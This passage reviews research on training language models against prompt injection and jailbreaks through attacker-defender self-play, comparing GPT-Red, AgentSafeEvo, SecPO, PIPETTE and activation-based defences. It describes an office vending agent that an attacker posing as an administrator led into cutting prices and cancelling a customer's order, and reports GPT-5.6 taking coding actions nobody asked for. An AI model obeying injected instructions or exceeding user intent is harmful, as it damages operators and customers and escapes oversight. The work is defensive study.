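GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent its attack to the real agent, posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said that new safeguards were being tested.

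### What happened to GPT-5.6

The table shows the main results for GPT-5.6. "Resisted" means that the attack did not achieve its goal.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's new attacks on the public challenge's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| The challenge's original human attacks | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them |
| Indirect injections from held-out sets | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% in one set |
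| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which it found at least one successful attack, while the result below 4% is the average success rate of individual attempts. An attacker with many attempts can succeed in a scenario even if most attempts fail, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison.

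OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the figures OpenAI added in August. About 0.05% of direct attempts succeeded against Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Indirect attempts succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest.

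If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9623²⁰ ≈ 54%.

In practice, some scenarios are easier to attack than others, which lowers this figure, and attackers learn from their failures, which raises it. OpenAI's tests also leave out the additional safeguards around a released model. The calculation only shows why a small average rate can matter when an attacker can keep trying.

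The held-out sets are a better test of whether GPT-5.6 learned something general. Wallace and colleagues ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and excluded programming agents from training. GPT-5.6 resisted 50% to 89% of the attacks in the held-out sets, well below its figures on the other tests, partly because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. Even a perfect model would score below 100% on some tests because of labeling mistakes and ambiguous tasks.

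OpenAI also tested for over-refusal, and reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

### How much of the improvement came from GPT-Red?

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several versions apart and differ in general ability as well as safety training. Wallace and colleagues do not compare GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% therefore shows that GPT-5.6 resists this class of attack much better, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from self-play.

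OpenAI's older tests of known injections suggest that other changes mattered too. The table shows how often successive models resisted these injections, with attacks through connected services such as email in the first row and stronger attacks through web search and other tools in the second.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
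| Search and other tools | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

Most of the improvement on connected services came with GPT-5.2. If OpenAI began using GPT-Red's precursors with GPT-5.3, as the announcement says, something else caused that improvement. Resistance to the stronger attacks rose more steadily, and the precursors may have contributed to most of that rise.

Jailbreaks provide a rough comparison because GPT-Red had less training on them. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.5 did, but resisted jailbreaks about equally well. We would expect this if GPT-Red's attacks caused the improvement, but OpenAI may also have changed other parts of its injection training. OpenAI called the jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test.

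GPT-Red also had less training on attacks through images and attacks over several turns. The lack of multi-turn training is a serious gap because multi-turn attacks often succeeded against the small models that academic teams had trained by self-play.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that these were about as resistant to known prompt injections as the earlier Instant models, which answer with little reasoning. OpenAI tested the new versions at their lowest reasoning settings, whereas Wallace and colleagues had tested GPT-5.6 at high settings, so resistance may depend partly on how much a model reasons before it acts.

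A more basic problem is that GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and carried out the main tests. It can adapt an attack to GPT-5.6 by testing drafts, which makes it a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But its weights come from training against models up to GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues do not report training it further against the finished GPT-5.6. After nine rounds, KataGo passed a similar test by beating nearly all the adversaries it had trained against, but it then lost to a new one. Participants in the public challenge wrote their attacks independently of GPT-Red, but they did so before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it.

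Errors in grading could also affect the results. In the direct-injection tasks, attackers often exploited ambiguous rules so that reasonable responses failed the automated check. Such an attack earns a reward without revealing a real weakness. OpenAI later made these tasks less ambiguous and their grader harder to exploit. It used the revised tasks for the figures it added in August.

Resisting hostile instructions is also only one part of safety. In separate tests on programming tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, for example by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the rates remained low. Nothing suggests that GPT-Red caused this, but training against outside attackers did not prevent it.

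### GPT-6 Astra and outside tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that Astra's training scaled up the GPT-Red approach. In the automated test of indirect injections, the share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. For direct injections, it reached 99.99%. At the new rate for indirect injections, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 4%, down from 54%.

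These tests again come from the GPT-Red programme, but the jailbreak tests include attackers that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. One test used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from such an attacker. A harder test used attackers that differed considerably from those in training and could respond to the model's answers over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which is some evidence that its robustness extends beyond the attackers it trained against. OpenAI attributes the gains to new robustness training techniques, so GPT-Red may not account for all of them.

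OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks on AI systems, to test Astra's resistance to indirect injection. Gray Swan's benchmark allows comparison of models from different developers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports results from Anthropic in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Claude Fable 5. Because these rates allow for repeated attempts, they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's rates for single attempts.

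Software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. In a separate test of attacks on browser agents, the success rate against Opus 5 fell from 3.7% to zero with two additional safeguards, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the rate against the smaller Sonnet 5 was only 0.93%. None of these results measures the effect of self-play, because they compare finished models and safeguards rather than training methods.

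### A controlled test with smaller agents

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of comparison missing for GPT-5.6. It trains separate attacker and defender models, both starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, on tasks that require tools. While GPT-Red usually changes one piece of content in an existing task, AgentSafeEvo's attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs. Its attacks fall into six classes, including direct and indirect injection, misleading tool descriptions, misinformation and jailbreaks.

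An untrained attacker could not reliably write valid tasks of this kind, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 hostile and 10,000 harmless examples. The attacker and defender then learned together from 6,000 hostile and 6,000 harmless starting points. For each starting point, the attacker wrote several tasks and the defender attempted each task several times.

A judge gave the defender +1 for staying safe or −1 for unsafe behaviour, and another +1 or −1 for completing or failing the legitimate part of the task. A safe refusal of an entirely harmful request counted as completion. The attacker's reward was the negative of the defender's average reward, so the game was zero-sum at the level of whole tasks.

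This reward has a drawback like the one Dennis and colleagues found in mazes with a walled-off goal. The attacker earns most from a task on which every attempt by the defender fails, but the training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so the defender learns nothing when they all score the same. Wang and colleagues respond by giving more weight to tasks with varied results. If σ is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on a task, the task's weight is

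1 + λ(σ − average σ) / (largest distance of any task's σ from the average).

The invented example below uses three tasks, four attempts at each, and λ = ½.

| Defender's four scores | Attacker's reward | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.75 |

The middle task has twice the weight of either other task in updates to both models. However, these weights don't change the rewards, so the attacker still gets the most reward from the first task. The method weakens but doesn't remove the attacker's incentive to write tasks from which the defender learns nothing. A reward based on regret might remove it.

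For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that kept writing new tasks but did not learn from the results. The next table gives averages over three runs. All figures are percentages except AgentHarm's score, which measures harmful behaviour. ALFWorld and ToolHop test planning and the use of several tools, without attacks.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
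|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1 | 31.0 | 17.8 |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 53.6 | 61.4 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, accuracy | 30.3 | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| ToolHop, accuracy | 21.8 | 39.4 | 48.0 |

The defender became safer and still carried out its tasks. All three versions scored about 66% on a third test of general ability, which measures whether a model calls the right function. On AgentDojo, training against new attacks produced most of the fall in attack success, and having the attacker learn as well added little.

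The version with a fixed attacker also lacked the special weights, so the table combines two effects. Replacing the fixed attacker with a learning one reduced attack success on Agent-SafetyBench from 31.0% to 22.9%, and adding the weights reduced it to 17.8%, so about three fifths of the total reduction came from letting the attacker learn. This is clearer evidence for a learning opponent than Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which the defender trained without an opponent had seen only plain requests. Here both attackers wrote new attacks, so novelty alone cannot explain the benefit.

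Applying the weights only to the attacker lowered attack success further, to 14.1%, but ALFWorld accuracy fell to 29.1%, slightly below the original model's. Wang and colleagues prefer to weight both models because this gave the best task performance.

They also tested saved attackers against saved defenders on 100 new starting points. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker, so there was no sign of cycling. Against the original defender, attack success rose from 55.8% for the initial attacker to 92.6% for the final one. The final defender reduced the final attacker's success only to 49.8%, so the low rates on public benchmarks give an incomplete picture of how the defender would fare against an attacker that had learned to exploit it.

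### The attacker as a hazard

Criminals could also use a model that finds new attacks, so OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and separate from the models it releases. Separate weights also avoid Self-RedTeam's problem of releasing a model that has practised writing attacks.

GPT-Red's methods are not secret, even though the model is private. Wallace and colleagues published examples of its attacks, along with evidence that GPT-5.6 resists them. But they note that one class of attack, text that imitates a model's own reasoning, works reliably against a wide range of models. Another research team discovered this class independently.

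A useful attacker also doesn't have to be as large as GPT-Red. Wang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter attacker only against another small model, but it also became more effective against four other models. Its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. They have withheld the system they used to create the hostile training data because of the risk of misuse.

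## How does it compare with training one model alone?

In co-training, the attacker keeps learning as long as the defender does. A developer can also train only the defender, on attacks from a fixed list, an automated search or an attacker that has finished its own training. In 2026, researchers reported low attack success rates for several methods of this kind, even against attackers that adapted to the finished model. Comparing the two approaches requires tests that can expose a weak defence, but many published scores come from easier tests.

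### How to test a defence

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including two that change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Over 500 participants in a competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Another defence adds a prompt that its designers optimised to block known jailbreaks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time.

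A convincing test therefore has several parts:

1. Use adaptive attacks, and let the attacker revise its attempts in light of the defender's responses.
2. Try several kinds of attacker, including search programs, trained models and people. If any of them succeeds reliably, the defence is not robust.
3. Report how many attempts the attacker had, and count a case as broken if any attempt succeeded.
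4. Check apparent successes by hand.
5. Measure performance on harmless tasks, to detect over-refusal.

Automatic grading can mislead. One benchmark counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the response. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) read 1,024 responses for *SecPO* and found that this rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate".

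### Training a model's internal activations

Some defences work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. Latent adversarial training alters these numbers to cause harmful behaviour, and trains the model to behave safely anyway. Circuit breakers train the model to divert the activations that harmful content produces into unrelated directions.

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with Self-RedTeam on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The harmless questions in the table are 250 handwritten ones that only sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

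| Method | Llama: attack success, disguised requests | Llama: harmless questions answered | Qwen: attack success, disguised requests | Qwen: harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 92.4 | 86.4 | 94.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 13.8 | 0.4 | 22.8 | 55.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 31.2 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 95.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.2 | 94.8 | 48.4 | 96.4 |

Latent adversarial training gave the lowest attack success rates, but the Llama model then refused almost every harmless question. The same model answered 82.4% of another set of harmless requests, worded like jailbreaks, so how much it over-refuses depends on the test. Circuit breakers preserved helpfulness but did not protect Qwen against disguised requests. These tests used fixed prompts, and circuit breakers are among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed.

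Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested a method that needs no attacker during training. Each example pairs a clean prompt with an attacked version of it. For prompt injection, the clean prompt lacks the injected instruction. For jailbreaks, it is the plainly worded harmful request, which the model is more likely to refuse. Both prompts end with the same six or so tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. Training minimises the sum, over all layers and these shared tokens, of

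‖h(attacked prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the original model. If an activation had only two components, (1, 2) for the clean prompt and (4, 6) for the attacked one, the penalty would be 3² + 4² = 25. The model lowers the penalty by processing the attacked prompt as if it were the clean one.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against each finished model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, with eight attempts per case for prompt injection and 40 for jailbreaks.

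| Model | Injection: original | Injection: after training | Jailbreak: original | Jailbreak: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 63 | 100 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 59 | 100 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91 | 50 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 37 | 94 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100 | at least 96 | 88 | 33 |

Gemma's result for injection shows that fixed tests can mislead, because ready-made attacks from the same benchmark had succeeded only 2% of the time. The jailbreak results are much better, but the attacker had 7 billion parameters and trained on just 15 harmful requests. An attacker that hardly ever succeeds also gets little feedback to learn from, like the exploiter that made no progress against strong chess agents. The jailbreak defence lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

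An alternative is to train the model to give the same reasoning and answer to the attacked prompt as to the clean one. Models trained this way were usually less robust under adaptive attack. Shah and colleagues suggest that this training makes safe answers depend on safe reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with text that favoured compliance, the models trained to match activations still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks, whereas most models trained on outputs often complied.

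### SecPO's imaginary secure model

SecPO builds on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier prompt-injection defence and another of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke. Like AdvGame, Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each attacked input, the good response w does what the user asked and the bad response l obeys the injection. The DPO formula compares the new model's probability for each response with the original model's on the same attacked input.

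Chen and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison, because the original model is easy to hijack and DPO discourages the new model from moving far from it. They imagine instead an oracle that ignores injections completely and otherwise behaves like the original model. The oracle's response to an attacked input must then have the same probability as the original model's response to the clean input. Developers can calculate that probability, because they made the attacked input by adding an injection to a clean one. SecPO therefore uses the ratio

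R(w) = P(w | attacked input) / P₀(w | clean input),

where P is the model being trained and P₀ is the original. It defines R(l) in the same way and leaves the rest of the DPO formula unchanged.

The change affects how strongly the model learns from each example. In both methods, the size of an update is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where

m = β [log R(w) − log R(l)]

and β is 0.1. Suppose DPO has raised m to 3. The factor is then about 0.05, so the example has little further effect. If the injection had raised the odds of the bad response in the original model by a factor of e²⁰, SecPO would measure m as 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1. Its factor would be 0.27, almost six times as large. (Such huge ratios are possible because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.) If the injection had not affected the original model, the two factors would be equal. SecPO therefore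 concentrates on the injections that worked best against the original model.

Chen and colleagues also made the training attacks harder. For each of about 19,000 examples, an attacking model proposed eight injections per round for 30 rounds. After each round, a judge scored the current defender's responses, and the attacker used the feedback in its next attempts. The defender then trained on the best of the 240 attempts. The attacks adapted to the current defender, but the attacker's weights never changed. The team ran this search while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reused the resulting attacks to train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6.

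They tested the finished models with three kinds of attack that they had not used in training: a genetic search, a tree search, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each finished model. The searches had 800 attempts per case, and the trained attacker had ten. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | Harder attacks, DPO | Harder attacks, SecPO |
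|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama, tree search | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama, trained attacker | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen, genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, tree search | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen, trained attacker | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Both changes helped in every row, and average scores on ordinary tasks stayed almost the same. The training examples involved no tools, but the defence also worked for agents. In 80 tool-using tasks from AgentDojo, genetic search succeeded against SecPO 8.8% of the time and against Meta-SecAlign 78.8% of the time. Many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. The method assumes that the system correctly labels which text is trusted. Chen and colleagues tested SecPO only with the models' reasoning switched off.

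Chen and colleagues report that SecPO matches GPT-5.5 on this AgentDojo test. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from precursors of GPT-Red, but the models also differ in size and other safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about the training methods. Chen and colleagues also note that ARLAS, an earlier method that trains an attacker and a defender together, had a reported gain of only about 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

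### PIPETTE's search for new strategies

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, do train an attacker, but against a frozen copy of the original model. The defender trains afterwards on the successful attacks. To keep these varied, a language model describes how each one diverts the agent from its task, and an algorithm reduces the descriptions to a small "dictionary" of recurring strategies. A judge then estimates how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful attack earns a bonus of

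1 − the share explained,

and a failed one earns no bonus. An attack that merely rewords a known strategy might be 90% explained and earn 0.1, while one with a mostly new strategy might earn 0.8. The dictionary keeps old strategies when it adds new ones, so the attacker cannot earn the bonus again by cycling back to them.

The defender learns by reinforcement learning to finish the user's task without obeying the injection. A single reward for the whole task doesn't show which step went wrong, so PIPETTE also scores each token by

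log [P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it)].

If the model would write a token with probability 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, its score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes it more likely. In a test on Qwen3-4B, adding this score raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 60.8% to 64.9%. The original model completed 61.9%.

The adaptive tests covered 40 AgentDojo tasks with about 250 attempts each. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which an attack succeeded.

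| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | PIPETTE | 0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | None | 40 | 70 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | SecOPD | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | Its built-in training only | 50 | 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | PIPETTE | 5 | 10 |

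SecOPD trains a model to respond to attacked inputs as it would to clean ones. PIPETTE's rates are lower than SecPO's, but the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and got fewer attempts, so the rates are not comparable. With 40 tasks, each success also changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The attacker trains only against the original model, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear during the defender's training. He and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that an attacker starting from scratch against the hardened model would succeed too rarely to learn. Co-training may avoid this problem by letting the attacker improve while the defender is still weak.

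### Costs

Self-RedTeam took 44% to 48% longer to train than the same model trained only as a defender, roughly in line with the 50% more samples it trained on. When training included the supervised conversation data, the two took almost the same time on Llama, and Self-RedTeam took about 15% longer on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table converts reported running times into GPU-hours.

| Training | Model size | GPU-hours |
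|---|---|---|
| Defender only, fixed requests | 8 billion | 7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 8 billion | 11 |
| SecPO, with attack search | 8 billion | 288, plus calls to outside models |
| SecPO, reusing attacks | 27 billion | 56 |
| AdvGame | 7 or 8 billion | up to 768 |

Training one model alone therefore doesn't always take less compute than co-training. SecPO's search tried about 4.6 million injections, which took far more compute than Self-RedTeam's single rewrite of each request. But a developer can reuse SecPO's attacks, whereas co-training starts again with each new defender. Activation consistency training needs no such search. Its injection defence used 500 attacked examples and 500 harmless ones, and it doesn't have to train on long reasoning traces.

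Testing can also be cheap. Chen and colleagues' version of the search by Nasr and colleagues costs less than $200 to run on 80 tasks, with up to 800 attempts per task.

### More data, harder data or an adapting opponent?

A co-trained defender may do better because it sees more attacks, because the attacks are harder, or because they adapt to its current weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' comparison with defender-only training does not separate these explanations, because self-play added training samples, disguised the requests and let the attacker learn, all at once.

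More data is not enough by itself. He and colleagues collected attacks with two earlier methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and with their own, then trained defenders on each collection by ordinary reinforcement learning. The last column shows the highest success rate among three attacks the defenders were not trained on.

| Model | Source of attacks | Number of attacks | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
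| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer, but the defenders trained on them were weaker. He et al. attribute this to PISmith's repeated use of a few strategies. The two sets of attacks differ in content as well as size, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of size alone.

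To isolate the effect of harder data, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 twice with SecOPD, changing only the injections in the training set. Genetic search succeeded in 86.7% of cases against the model trained on the original injections and in 34.4% against the model trained on optimised ones. The trained attacker's success rate fell from 9.0% to 0.4%. The optimised injections came from the earlier search against Llama, so they could not have adapted to Qwen. Much of the benefit of strong attacks is therefore available without a live opponent.

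The evidence that an adapting opponent helps is less clear. The comparisons for GPT-Red and AgentSafeEvo favoured an attacker that learned over one that did not, but learning also made the attacker stronger, which could explain the result. Adaptation might help by making attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But they did not train new defenders on the two sets of attacks to see which worked better, and PIPETTE obtained varied attacks against a frozen model by rewarding new strategies.

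A cleaner experiment would train four copies of the same defender, each with one of these sources of attacks:

1. A fixed list of ordinary attacks.
2. A collection that a strong attacker had gathered against the original model.
3. All the attacks from a completed co-training run, in random order.
4. A live attacker that learns alongside the defender.

Every copy would train on the same number of attacks, with the same judge and learning method. Each would also use the same total computation, including what was used to produce the attacks. If the attacks took less computation to produce, the defender could use the remainder to practise more responses to each one. Comparing the first two copies would measure the value of harder attacks, and comparing the last two would measure the value of attacks that respond to the defender. An extra run with twice as many ordinary attacks would show how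 much the number of attacks matters.

The random order in the third case is important because an identical defender facing the attacks in their original order would develop much as the first one had, so each attack would still arrive when it was most useful. Shuffling removes that timing, but it also removes any progression from easy to hard attacks. A further run could preserve the progression by sorting the recorded attacks by difficulty.

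The researchers would then freeze all the defenders and train new attackers against each with equal budgets, as in the Go experiments. They would repeat the whole experiment with several random seeds. If the defender trained on shuffled attacks did as well as the co-trained one, developers could train one strong attacker and reuse its attacks on many models.
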